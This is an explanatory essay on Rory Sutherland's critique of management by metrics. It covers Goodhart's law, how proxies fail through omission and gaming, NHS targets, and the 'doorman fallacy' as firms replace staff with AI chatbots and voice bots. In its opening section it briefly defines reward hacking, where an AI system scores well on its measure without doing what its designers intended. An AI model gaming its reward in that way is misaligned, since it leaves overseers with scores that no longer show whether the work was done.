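# Rory Sutherland's critique of management by metrics, and its parallel in AI systems that optimise proxies

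## Rory Sutherland, proxy measures and Goodhart's law

Rory Sutherland, a British advertising executive and vice-chairman of Ogilvy UK, argues that organisations chase what they can easily count and lose value that they do not count. He makes the case in columns, talks and interviews, mostly through stories. The best known is about a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door. Economists and social scientists call much the same problem Goodhart's law. People who train AI systems call one version of it reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

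Sutherland formed his view in direct marketing, the most heavily measured part of advertising. According to *Dancing to a different beat*, Ashley Potter's profile for Warwick Business School, he gave up a job teaching Latin in September 1988 to join Ogilvy & Mather Direct, the agency's direct-marketing arm. Direct marketers ask readers to reply by coupon or phone, so they can count who responded. Some of the results were ones that nobody could explain. With one credit card offer, the layout of the application form affected the response more than the interest rate did. In Roger Dooley's *Alchemy* (2019), an interview about Sutherland's book of that name, Sutherland recalls that markedly more people answered a letter if it gave them 14 days to reply. He concluded from this that ideas that sound illogical are often worth testing.

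He later found an academic vocabulary for such oddities in behavioural economics. He co-founded Ogilvychange, the agency's behavioural science practice. According to Business of Software's *How Can We Use Tech to Hack the Human Consciousness?*, psychology graduates there look for tiny changes of context that have very large effects. He also writes the Wiki Man column in *The Spectator*, a British weekly.

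Sutherland does not oppose measurement itself. In an interview transcribed in Coconote's *Marketing Insights for Business Success*, he accepts that marketers can measure their work, but warns them not to mistake the part they have measured for its whole value. He also objects when firms rule out an activity merely because nobody can quantify it.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a town council that wants its library to be useful to residents might use the number of loans as a proxy, because it cannot measure usefulness directly. If the council asks for 5,000 loans a month, that figure is a target. If it judges the librarian by the number of loans, that number becomes a key performance indicator (KPI), a number by which an organisation judges a person, team or activity.

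### What Goodhart said, and what Strathern made of it

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), he says the Bank asked him to find out whether the amount of money people wanted to hold moved predictably with incomes and interest rates. In 1970 he and his colleagues reported that it did. The Bank used the finding as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending, because if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates alone could limit money growth.

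The limits ended in 1971, leaving banks free to compete for deposits. They offered interest rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Goodhart's equation had lasted a couple of years, but in 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. The equation for a narrower definition of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, still held up well. Goodhart saw the same pattern abroad, where the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked.

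Goodhart joked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted in 2018, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deep analysis. He offers reasons why it might hold. People under a new rule have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities want to show success and may ignore manipulation they notice.

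The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the inspection of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, or 2:1, which becomes less useful for telling students apart as more of them expect to get one. Sutherland, who left Cambridge with a 2:2, has criticised the same proxy from the employer's side. Potter reports that he once used his column to ask graduates with a 2:2 to apply to Ogilvy.

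Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and incomes, which breaks down when someone changes one to control the other. Strathern's sentence mentions only one quantity and applies to any target. Strathern also states without qualification that the measure stops being good, whereas Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse.

The economics writer Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that the popular wording of Goodhart's law is wrong. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. If a government wants to eliminate smallpox, the number of infections is a very good guide to its progress. Goodhart was writing about policymakers who rely on a statistical regularity because they cannot observe the thing they care about. Davies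 therefore advises targeting the thing itself, even if a related quantity is much easier to measure. He would call "teaching to the test" a failure to test for the right outcomes. He also thinks managers of anything large need numbers regardless, since no one can hold all of a big system in their head.

His follow-up, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, adds that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he is a poor authority to cite against the use of targets.

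Davies has the history right. It is less clear that his distinction exempts many targets in practice, because few goals can be measured directly. One reader replied to him that officials count only the smallpox infections that are detected or reported, and could lower that number by testing less. Davies would class this as a problem of accuracy, separate from Goodhart's law, and organisations can sometimes manage it, for instance by not letting the central bank compile the inflation figures. But Sutherland takes his examples from marketing and customer service, where the goal is something like goodwill or future custom. Goodwill has no direct measure, and nearly every number in those trades is a proxy, so even Goodhart's narrow wording applies to them.

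### Omission and gaming

In the interview on Coconote, Sutherland gives the popular form of Goodhart's law: "Any metric that becomes a target loses its value as a metric." But he brings it up beside cases in which no metric lost its value. He argues that high street banks spend on winning new customers and neglect the ones they have, because new accounts show up in the figures at once and the damage from bad service might take five years to appear. In that example, the count of new accounts stays accurate and nobody has manipulated it.

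Later in the same conversation, Sutherland cites Goodhart's law again, using coffee shops as an example. Staff stack the chairs early so they can leave on time, and customers stay away. Managers see sales fall after 3.30 and conclude that nobody wants coffee in the late afternoon. Mistaking the cause of a fall in sales is probably a common error, but it isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because the sales figures didn't become less reliable by being made a target.

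Sutherland's examples mix two failures that are useful to separate. In omission, a proxy leaves out part of the goal, so the organisation treats the missing part as worth nothing. In gaming, someone raises the number without advancing the goal. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) similarly distinguishes choosing metrics closer to the goal from stopping people from exploiting the remaining gap. Manheim's example of omission is a school whose measured results are half reading and half arithmetic. Science, art and physical education then count for 0%, although no one decided that they were worthless.

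Or suppose the librarian in the earlier example spends an hour a day helping pensioners with official forms. This produces no loans, so the council moves him to the issue desk for that hour. Loans rise, and all of them are genuine, but the pensioners no longer get his help.

Most of Sutherland's examples are of this sort. In Future Commerce's *Rory Sutherland on the Fat Tail of Marketing* (2025), he describes McDonald's outlets that take orders only by touchscreen. A customer in a hurry can't ask a screen what is ready now, as they could ask a person. The firm can measure what it saves on staff, but not the orders that such customers never place.

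Sutherland's best story about gaming a metric involves pizza vouchers. As supermarket.co.za's *Delight your customers* retells it, a restaurant owner printed vouchers for 20% off and sent his staff into the street to hand them out. He tracked conversion, the share of each employee's vouchers that led to a sale. Some staff managed 20%, others 30% or 40%, and one waiter managed 100%. When the delighted owner asked him how, the waiter said he had waited outside until a queue formed and then given everyone in it the discount.

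Suppose a pizza costs £10, a voucher takes £2 off, and each member of staff has 50 vouchers. The waiter in front of the queue records 50 sales, all to people who were about to pay full price, which costs the owner £100. A colleague records ten sales because only 20% of her vouchers are used. If those ten people would otherwise have eaten elsewhere, she has brought in £80. The owner's league table ranks the waiter above her because he has five times as many sales.

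This is a parable, retold second-hand with no restaurant, town or date. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the company SparkToro, tells a similar tale, "The Parable of the Pizzeria", to criticise advertising channels that claim credit for sales they did not cause. The parable shows how a conversion rate can mislead, which readers can check by arithmetic, but it is not evidence of how often waiters or advertisers behave this way.

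The two failures also need different remedies. Manheim suggests that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as hours spent in art classes, would ease the pressure to drop it. His remedies for gaming include secret metrics, random weights and metrics that managers choose only after the work is done. These would not have helped the pensioners unless someone had measured the help they were getting.

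### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offers a finer classification, distinguishing four ways in which the relationship between a metric M and a goal G can break down. In its setup, a regulator, meaning anyone in charge, wants G but can see only M, and so acts on M.

Regressional failure comes from noise, so it affects any inexact proxy. If M equals G plus random error, choosing the option with the highest M partly selects for lucky error. Suppose exam scores are the sum of ability and luck, which follow bell curves with equal spread. Candidates who score 20 points above the mean will then have ability that is, on average, only 10 points above the mean.

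In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the relationship between a measure and what it stands for holds in the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Its readings may track storm damage well on most days but poorly in a hurricane.

In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Manheim observes elsewhere that pupils who sit at the front of a class typically get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front, that pattern will probably disappear.

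Adversarial failure requires other people with aims of their own. Some of them exploit a metric that the regulator already uses. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly warned that the more a social indicator matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it. In other cases the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they consider historically doubtful, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. The reward gives the agent a reason to improve the metric, in addition to its existing goals. The agent then looks for a factor that the regulator had ignored, perhaps because it had never varied, and changes it.

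The pizza vouchers fit the cobra effect closely. The ignored factor is whether the person taking the voucher already meant to buy a pizza. While all the staff stood among passers-by, this hardly varied, and a redeemed voucher was a fairly good sign of a new customer. The waiter found a spot where everyone already meant to buy. However, the retelling mentions no bonus, so the reward must have been the owner's good opinion or finishing a dull job quickly.

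The owner also made a mistake, which looks more like the extremal variant. He singled out the 100% rate as genius, when a rate so far above everyone else's was the most likely to mean something different. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

Omission is closest to what they call an ignored additional cause, where the goal depends on several things and the metric tracks only some of them. It does not have its own category among the four. They argue that ignoring a cause makes regressional or extremal errors worse, even when nobody is gaming the metric. A manager who stops all cheating may therefore still be managing badly.

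## Why organisations favour cost, time and other things they can count

Across his columns and interviews, Sutherland gives four reasons why sensible managers neglect the parts of a job that produce no numbers, though he has never set them out in order. Money goes to quick results with an obvious cause. Firms treat anything they have not measured as if it were worth zero. Bosses punish costs but overlook missed opportunities. Investors make firms alike by judging them all by the same metrics.

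### Quick results attract the money

In *The value of nothing*, a January 2022 column, Sutherland recalls how credit card companies spent their marketing budgets. They had plenty of money for testing letters to recruit customers, because they could soon count the replies. They also paid call centres to test ways of talking people out of cancelling. Customers got very little between joining and leaving. An agency that proposed sending customers a birthday card had almost no chance of getting a budget, because nobody could show what the card would earn. According to LBBOnline, he told marketers at a 2022 conference that they were testing "what's easy to test" instead of what was important.

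But a birthday card is easy to test. Suppose the company sends a £1 card to 50,000 customers chosen at random and nothing to another 50,000. A year later, 10% of the customers without a card have cancelled, against 9.5% of those who got one. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. The cards cost £50,000 and kept 250 customers, or £200 for each customer kept. The company can then decide whether a customer is worth that much. The random comparison group would let it measure the card's effect even after a year, although Sutherland writes that by the time slow effects emerge, nobody can disentangle what one communication contributed.

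Researchers have measured slow effects for whole campaigns too. The trade publication PPC Land cites work by Google and several partners, who found that the returns from marketing in months five to 24 matched those of the first four months. TransUnion and MMA Global put the long-term effect at 1.8 times the short-term one for Ally Bank, and at up to six times for the supermarket chain Kroger. Google sells advertising and TransUnion sells measurement, so both have reason to like such results. If the figures are roughly right, firms that look only at the first few months miss a lot, as Sutherland argues, but the later effects can be measured. The part of his premise that still holds is the delay. The birthday card test takes a year, and a manager who must defend this quarter's budget may not wait for it.

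### Firms count the unmeasured as zero

In a talk recorded in May 2026, Sutherland said that marketers, unlike engineers, do not have a number for everything that matters. His example was word of mouth, which firms have no figure for and so count as zero in their models. He compared this to plotting a course to the moon without allowing for gravity.

Sutherland makes a similar point about call centres in the World Federation of Advertisers podcast *Rory Sutherland on fat-tailed marketing and why creativity outperforms efficiency*. Salespeople can point to their sales, but a call centre worker who calms an angry customer can't show that the customer would otherwise have cancelled, so the firm sees only a wage to cut. Sutherland thinks the best of these workers should earn six figures.

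Sutherland's comparison with gravity makes his case look stronger than it is. A navigator knows which way gravity pulls and how hard. A manager who doesn't know whether word of mouth is mostly praise or complaint, or how much effect it has, might do no better than to leave it out. This premise shows that firms are losing value only if the effects they ignore are mostly good. That is plausible for a well-handled phone call but less obvious for a birthday card from a bank, which some customers would find irritating.

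### Bosses punish costs and overlook missed sales

Sutherland told the interview site Thought Economics about driving along the A40 in Wales at about ten at night, looking for milk. The service station was dark, but he remembered that it never closed, so he turned in. It was open and empty. The man at the counter thought someone on the previous shift had probably forgotten to switch on the lights, and he didn't seem bothered. Sutherland reckoned the station would lose £1,000 in sales by morning because it was dark. He said the same man would have lost his job for eating a chocolate bar without paying.

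The £1,000 is a guess. At £25 a customer, it means 40 customers in eight hours, or one every 12 minutes. Sutherland was there for 10 or 15 minutes, so he could easily have found the shop empty even with every light on. The comparison with the chocolate bar is also unfair, because employers sack thieves for dishonesty, not for the price of the chocolate. A better comparison would be a worker who forgot to shut the freezer, and he might well get away with a telling-off. The owner could find out what the lights are worth by comparing the till records for lit and unlit nights, and this firm's trouble was that nobody had done so.

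Firms record costs in their accounts and make someone responsible for them, but they usually do neither for opportunity costs, the value of whatever they gave up. In The Irish Times' *Marketing and the science of ‘knowing what economists are wrong about’*, Sutherland says managers cling to numerical models chiefly to avoid blame, since someone who followed the model can't be accused of bad judgement.

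### Shared metrics make firms alike

In the May 2026 talk, Sutherland argued that big companies grow alike because fund managers and other intermediaries judge them all by the same metrics. These intermediaries have to justify themselves month by month, so they need measures that let them compare firms. Sutherland likened the companies to New World and Old World vultures, which evolved separately but look nearly identical because both eat carrion. (He apparently got the analogy from an AI model. He also wrongly said that New World vultures descend from cranes, but the error doesn't affect the analogy.) Firms judged by the same metrics then compete on price, he argued, and he predicted that most listed companies would use AI mainly to cut costs.

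Sutherland cited Goodhart's law here too. It applies to quarterly earnings, because once managers cut maintenance to hit a forecast, hitting it gives investors less evidence of the firm's health. But it doesn't fit the point about the vultures, because firms could become identical while every shared metric stayed accurate. Investors also have a good reason to want common measures, since a company that picks its own can pick flattering ones.

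According to the talk, 80% of managers in very large organisations would cancel a project they were confident would be very profitable, purely to meet a quarterly target. PPC Land names no source for this figure, but a likely origin is a survey of finance chiefs reported in Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. The survey received responses from 401 firms, a response rate of about 10%, and most of the results are based on 312 listed companies. The researchers asked what each company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Of those who answered, 79.9% agreed that the company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% agreed that it might delay a new project at a small sacrifice in value. Neither answer amounts to cancelling a very profitable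 project.

They also asked the executives about a company whose capital costs 12%. It finds a project that returns 16%, but starting it will take ten cents a share off this quarter's earnings. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. When the project would bring earnings down from $2.00 to $1.90, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. When it would bring them from $1.90 to $1.80, below the forecast, the average fell to 59%. Only 10% of the executives gave the project no chance.

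So the pressure is real, but much weaker than Sutherland's figure implies. The survey does support his point about blame. More than three-quarters of the executives agreed that concern for their reputation helps explain why managers want to hit the benchmark, and one told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." The survey recorded what executives said firms would do, rather than what firms did. Some executives also defended the practice, because investors react so harshly to a missed forecast that giving up a little value to avoid one may be sensible.

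The results give less support to the idea that investors are to blame. The 46 privately owned firms in the sample answered much as the listed ones did. About 86% of them might cut discretionary spending, and they put the chance of starting the project that would make them miss the forecast at 63%. But the group is small, and private firms aren't always family firms, which are the kind Sutherland admires. His evidence for family firms is that they won four of the five gold prizes at one set of advertising effectiveness awards. It's hard to conclude much from that without knowing how many of the entrants were family firms.

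### Forty minutes off the journey to Paris

Sutherland's best-known example about time is the Eurostar, the train from London to Paris. In the TED talk *Life lessons from an ad man*, Sutherland (2009) said that engineers had been asked to make the journey better. According to the transcript on digitalcast.jp, they spent £6 billion on new track from London to the coast and cut about 40 minutes from a trip of three and a half hours. He joked that the money could instead have paid supermodels to hand out fine wine on board. In a later talk on Coconote, he argued more seriously that spending 1% of the money, or £60 million, on good Wi-Fi would have done more for passengers than saving the 40 minutes.

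Sutherland is right about the cost, which the National Audit Office's *The completion and sale of High Speed 1* (2012) gives as £6.16 billion for building the line. He is also about right on the time saved. The Department for Transport's *First Interim Evaluation of the Impacts of High Speed 1* puts it at 33 minutes, and published journey times suggest 41. The first section of track cut the trip by 21 minutes in 2003, to 2 hours 35 minutes, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *high speed 1*, so the old journey took just under three hours. After the rest of the line opened in November 2007, the trip took 2 hours 15 minutes, according to Londonist's *Eurostar Posts Pleasing Passenger Numbers* (2008). Sutherland gave the old journey as three and a half hours, which made a saving of 23% look like one of 19%.

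The new line attracted more passengers. Eurostar carried 8.26 million people in 2007, according to The Irish Times' *Eurostar posts record figures*, and Railway Gazette reports 9.11 million for 2008, a rise of 10.3%. Growth was above 21% in the first quarter of 2008, before a fire in the Channel Tunnel that September held it back. The trains had also moved to the restored St Pancras station, so speed wasn't the only change. Passenger numbers still fell well short of the government's hopes, and the 9.7 million journeys in 2011 were about 30% below the 1998 forecasts.

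The Department for Transport's evaluators estimated that over 60 years the line would return 53p of benefit for every pound of cost, or 64p with effects on the wider economy. An obsession with measurement did not cause this loss, although the result seems to support Sutherland's critique. The 1998 business case had put the return at £1.50 for every pound, partly by including an estimate for regeneration, one of the hardest benefits to measure, and forecasts of passengers who never came, so stricter accounting might have stopped the project.

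The government also wanted the line to revive parts of east London and carry commuters, as well as improve the trip to Paris. Trains from Ashford in Kent now reach London 47 minutes sooner. The National Audit Office valued the time that all passengers would save at £7.0 billion, against a net cost to taxpayers of £10.2 billion. Contrary to what Sutherland's second premise predicts, it still declined to call the line poor value outright, because it could not measure benefits such as regeneration and less crowded trains.

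Sutherland's argument about how analysts value travel time is stronger. The auditors assumed that all the time saved by business travellers became productive work or a saving to their employers. But a passenger who can work on the train loses less working time to the journey, so good Wi-Fi reduces the value of a faster train. Sutherland has no figures to show whether spending £60 million on Wi-Fi would have been better than building the new line.

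### When only half the job has a number

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewarding people on accurate measures can backfire even when nobody is careless. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides his effort between two tasks. His employer can measure one accurately but cannot measure the other. Effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, so a bonus for the measured task draws him away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does best to pay a flat wage.

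In the library example, a librarian paid per loan will neglect the pensioners' forms, while on a flat wage he may do both jobs. This assumes that he will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and that the tasks compete for his effort. If pensioners who came for help usually left with a book, a bonus for loans would encourage both tasks. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person, who earns a bonus, and the rest to another, who earns a flat wage.

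Their employer knows that the unmeasured task exists and reduces the bonus to protect it, whereas Sutherland's managers have forgotten the task.

In The Spectator's *The whole picture* (2021), Sutherland writes that the old management slogan "What gets measured gets managed" began as a criticism. He says the full version warns that this happens even when the measuring is pointless or harms the organisation. He appears to have mistaken a late paraphrase for the original. The long version seems to come from the columnist Simon Caulkin, who was summing up V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956) in *The Observer* in 2008. Ridgway described an employment agency that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. They got through plenty of interviews and paid less attention to finding people jobs. By the time Caulkin wrote, managers had been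 using similar phrases as plain advice for decades. Tom Peters and Robert Waterman quoted "what gets measured gets done" with approval in *In Search of Excellence* (1982).

England's health service was a large-scale test of such warnings. In the early 2000s the government set targets for hospitals and ambulance services, published star ratings and threatened to sack failing managers. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reviewed the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), using official statistics and inspectors' reports. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004.

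They also found that hospitals and ambulance services gamed the targets. Inspectors reported that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some patients waited in ambulances outside the hospital until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours. In the worst case, an eye hospital in Bristol met its target for first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. The first appointments were genuine, but the hospital neglected the work that had no target, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. Bevan and Hood could not say how common such cases were, because nobody had audited the figures systematically.

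In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied whether the four-hour target helped patients. Hospital records show a spike in patients leaving the emergency department just before four hours. The economists estimated what waits and deaths would have been without the target, using patients whose waits were too short for it to matter. They concluded that the target cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, some of them probably just to meet the target. Yet deaths among affected patients fell by 14%, and the shorter waits seemed to explain this better than the extra admissions did.

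The four-hour limit was crude and staff gamed it, but it still appears to have saved lives, which is a serious problem for any general case against targets. The estimate relies on a reconstruction of what would have happened without the target, since every English hospital had it, and it would miss any harm to patients on other wards. The result probably differed from Bristol's because waiting is itself dangerous for emergency patients, so a shorter wait was part of the goal. Bristol's target covered the first appointment but not the later ones that protected people's sight.

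### Anecdote and evidence

If nobody has measured the value that firms are losing, Sutherland can't know that they are losing it. He also gains from the claim, because Ogilvy sells work whose benefits are slow and hard to trace, and a client who accepts his argument will spend more on it and ask for less proof. He told the WFA podcast that Ogilvy had charged for his talks for 25 years and kept the money. He also said there that Ogilvy's idea of printing "member since" on American Express cards had been worth more than a billion dollars, citing people at American Express. None of this makes him wrong, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than his word. Graham and colleagues, who had no advertising to sell, also found that firms would cut advertising to meet a target.

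Sutherland's best explanation, which he gave to Thought Economics, is a comparison with police work. Detectives go from door to door asking whether anyone noticed anything unusual. The replies would not convict anybody, but they tell the police where to look. The police need evidence that will stand up in court only later. Businesses, he says, demand courtroom evidence at the start, so they never begin the enquiry. No data showed a market for Red Bull or Nespresso before someone tried to sell them.

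Sutherland illustrates this with the arrest of the serial killer Peter Sutcliffe, the Yorkshire Ripper. Two officers stopped Sutcliffe over false number plates. According to Sutherland, one of them later thought it odd that Sutcliffe had parked facing outwards, so they went back and found the tools he had hidden nearby.

The same case shows the danger of anecdote. For the previous 18 months, detectives had been looking for a man with a Wearside accent because a hoaxer had sent them a tape. Sutcliffe, a Yorkshireman, did not fit, and he killed three more women after the tape arrived. The tape, like the parked car, was a striking clue with no proof behind it, but senior detectives built a manhunt on it, whereas the officers checked the car within a day.

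The analogy therefore justifies less than Sutherland wants. It supports letting staff follow up odd observations and giving them small budgets to try ideas they can't justify with figures. It doesn't show that the value he describes exists, and his list of products that succeeded without evidence omits the ones that failed. By his own standard, most of his examples are still at the door-to-door stage. The birthday card, the unlit sign and the Wi-Fi would all have been cheap to test, but he reports no tests of them.

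## The hotel doorman and the replacement of staff by AI

Sutherland reports no test of his hotel doorman either, yet the example has become a standard warning against replacing staff with AI. He aimed it at technology from the start, though the original column didn't mention AI. In *Reducing activities to their core misses the point*, Sutherland (2018) accused technologists of reducing an operation to one narrow function and then automating that function. An automatic door can't replace a doorman, he wrote, because the doorman also recognises guests, provides security and signals the hotel's status. He also criticised the belief that most shopping would move online, which he thought ignored how people combine a trip to the shops with seeing friends, haircuts and dry-cleaning.

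Sutherland named this error the doorman fallacy in his book *Alchemy* (2019). It means defining a job by its most visible task, automating that task, and losing the job's other functions. Gediminas Lipnickas, a marketing lecturer, summarised the example in a 2025 article for The Conversation. A business consultant sees a man who stands by the entrance, makes small talk and sometimes opens the door. The consultant misses that the doorman also makes guests feel welcome, hails taxis, keeps the building secure, discourages bad behaviour, looks after regulars and makes the hotel seem grander.

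Sutherland makes much the same case for call centres. In another Spectator column, he describes phoning a client's call centre and getting such good service that he asked the firm how it did it. The firm said it probably overpaid its staff. They worked 20 miles from the nearest large city, so they stayed for decades, became very good at the job and cost almost nothing in recruitment and training. He expected consultants to propose moving the work abroad eventually. But recruitment and training costs appear in a firm's accounts, so a competent consultant would weigh them against the high wages.

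None of these versions names a hotel that replaced its doorman with an automatic door. Mike Amundsen opens an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly with a Chicago hotel that installed automatic doors, after which guests stopped lingering and fewer taxis pulled up. He doesn't name the hotel or give figures, so his example is no better as evidence than Sutherland's.

### What a doorman has to be worth

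Some invented figures show how far room rates would have to fall to cancel the saving from sacking the doorman. Curiosity Chronicle's *The Doorman Fallacy* (2026), a popular retelling, puts his cost at $40,000 a year. Suppose he costs £40,000 a year, the automatic door costs nothing, and the hotel has 150 rooms with an average occupancy of 70%. It then sells 150 × 0.7 × 365 = 38,325 room-nights a year. Dividing £40,000 by 38,325 gives about £1.04, so a fall of that much in the average room rate would cancel the saving.

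A fall of £1.04 on a rate of £150 a night is 0.7%. Room rates vary far more than that with the season and the day of the week, so the manager would probably never notice. The example is most useful for showing that a loss big enough to cancel the £40,000 saving can be too small to see in the hotel's own figures, while the saving is obvious to everyone.

The same calculation can favour the automatic door. If the lost functions are worth only 50p a room-night, the hotel loses about £19,000 in revenue but is still £21,000 better off. A hotel with 20 rooms sells 5,110 room-nights at the same occupancy, so its doorman would have to add £7.83 to each to break even, which is presumably why small hotels don't have one. The hotel may not lose all his functions, either, because a receptionist can greet the regulars and guests can order taxis on their phones.

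So a manager can learn from the example what to check before sacking the doorman, but not whether to go ahead. A hotel chain could find out with a randomised trial like the one for birthday cards, though it would need a lot of hotels to detect a difference of £1.

### An option that becomes an obligation

Sutherland addresses AI directly in *AI will take jobs*, his December 2025 column in The Spectator. He repeats his complaint that finance and procurement staff take credit for savings while nobody is held responsible for the lost sales. His example this time is self-checkout tills, which make a large family shop a nuisance.

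He expects the same to happen with AI. Investors have put so much money into it that its makers need paying customers quickly. They could sell it as a way to help people do their jobs better, but that would take too long to pay off, so they will sell it as a way to cut the wage bill. He also predicts that frontline workers will be the first to lose their jobs, while the finance, compliance and human resources departments survive.

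The first prediction looks about right for call centres. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that the call centre operator TP wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cuts. The head of TaskUs, another outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

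The second prediction has at least one large exception. *The Doorman Fallacy* (Petridis, 2026), an analysis for the research firm IBISWorld, reports that IBM's internal assistant handles 94% of routine human resources queries, and that IBM says AI has replaced hundreds of jobs in that department. These are the office jobs that Sutherland thought AI should take but wouldn't.

In the column, Sutherland also contrasts options with obligations. Ticket machines at railway stations were a welcome option for passengers who knew what they wanted and didn't want to queue. Then the railways closed ticket offices, and passengers unsure which ticket to buy had nobody to ask. "A lot of technology arrives as an option and ends up as an obligation," he had earlier told Future Commerce.

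This is a better guide to using AI than the doorman example, because it doesn't require anyone to list a job's hidden functions in advance. A firm that keeps both the machine and the clerk can see which customers still choose the clerk, and for what. But Sutherland says little about what it costs to keep both. If nine in ten passengers move to the machines, a clerk who used to serve 200 people a day serves 20 for the same wage, so each ticket the clerk sells costs ten times as much in wages. An accountant may well be right to propose closing the window at that point.

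### Machines that fail at the visible task

Lipnickas argues that companies are judging their employees by basic tasks, such as answering phones or taking food orders, as the consultant judged the doorman. He cites Taco Bell, which put AI voice ordering into its drive-throughs. Customers complained and posted videos of its mistakes. The chain's technology chief then conceded that people might handle orders better at busy times. Petridis adds the example of Air Canada, whose website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

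The drive-through and help-page systems are not good examples of the doorman fallacy, because they failed at their visible tasks of taking orders correctly and giving correct information. Sutherland warns about an automatic door that works perfectly and still leaves the hotel worse off. The difference matters for any forecast, because better AI will fix wrong orders and false information, but it won't necessarily restore functions that nobody has asked it to perform.

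Amundsen comes closer to Sutherland's point. He blames dashboards that count calls answered, tickets closed and customer contacts avoided, because they leave out reassurance and problem-solving. He proposes measuring those things as well and using AI to coach staff. CX Foundation (2026) names two measures of avoided contact, containment and deflection. Containment is the share of enquiries that a bot finishes without passing the customer to a person, and deflection is the share that never reach staff. Both can rise when customers give up in disgust, because those customers don't reach a person either.

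### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commentators' favourite example is the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender. In June 2025 it introduced a voice bot on its enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist. In July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The bank's reason, ITPro reports, was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

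Even if that figure was right, it doesn't obviously justify the cut. Two thousand calls a week spread over 45 people is about nine each per working day, or one every 50 minutes. Most call centre staff surely answer more than that. The bot may also have shortened the calls that still reached staff, but the bank gave the number of calls as its reason.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, said the figure was false. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, it said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let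 the 45 workers choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving with a payment.

Amundsen says the bank reversed its decision after realising that the staff were not redundant, and explains that they were "context interpreters, not just phone operators". The bank claimed less in its statement. According to the union, managers admitted that they had failed to consider that a rise in calls would continue for several months. That was a bad forecast of call numbers, and answering calls is the most visible part of the job. The affair shows a firm cutting staff too early on the basis of a weak figure, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the staff did valuable work that the bank couldn't see.

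The bank has continued to adopt AI since the reversal. In February 2026 Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced a three-year, A$90 million programme to train staff and help them move between jobs. Australian Financial Review's *CBA CEO Matt Comyn Aims to Balance Job Cuts* (2026) reported that the bank was cutting 300 jobs at the same time. In May its chief executive said smaller teams would do some of the bank's work, according to The Star's *Top Australian banker flags job cuts as more AI tools roll out* (2026). The reversal covered less than 0.1% of the bank's more than 50,000 employees.

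The bank also had an earlier success that commentators rarely mention. In November 2024, before the voice bot, Commonwealth Bank (2024) said that AI messaging in its app had helped to cut call centre waiting times by 40% in a year. This is the bank's own claim, and other causes may have contributed, but shorter waits benefit customers as well as saving the bank money.

### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, fits Sutherland's argument better. In early 2024 it introduced a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology and said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", as Finextra reports. Klarna would hire people again, and customers would always be able to reach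 a human.

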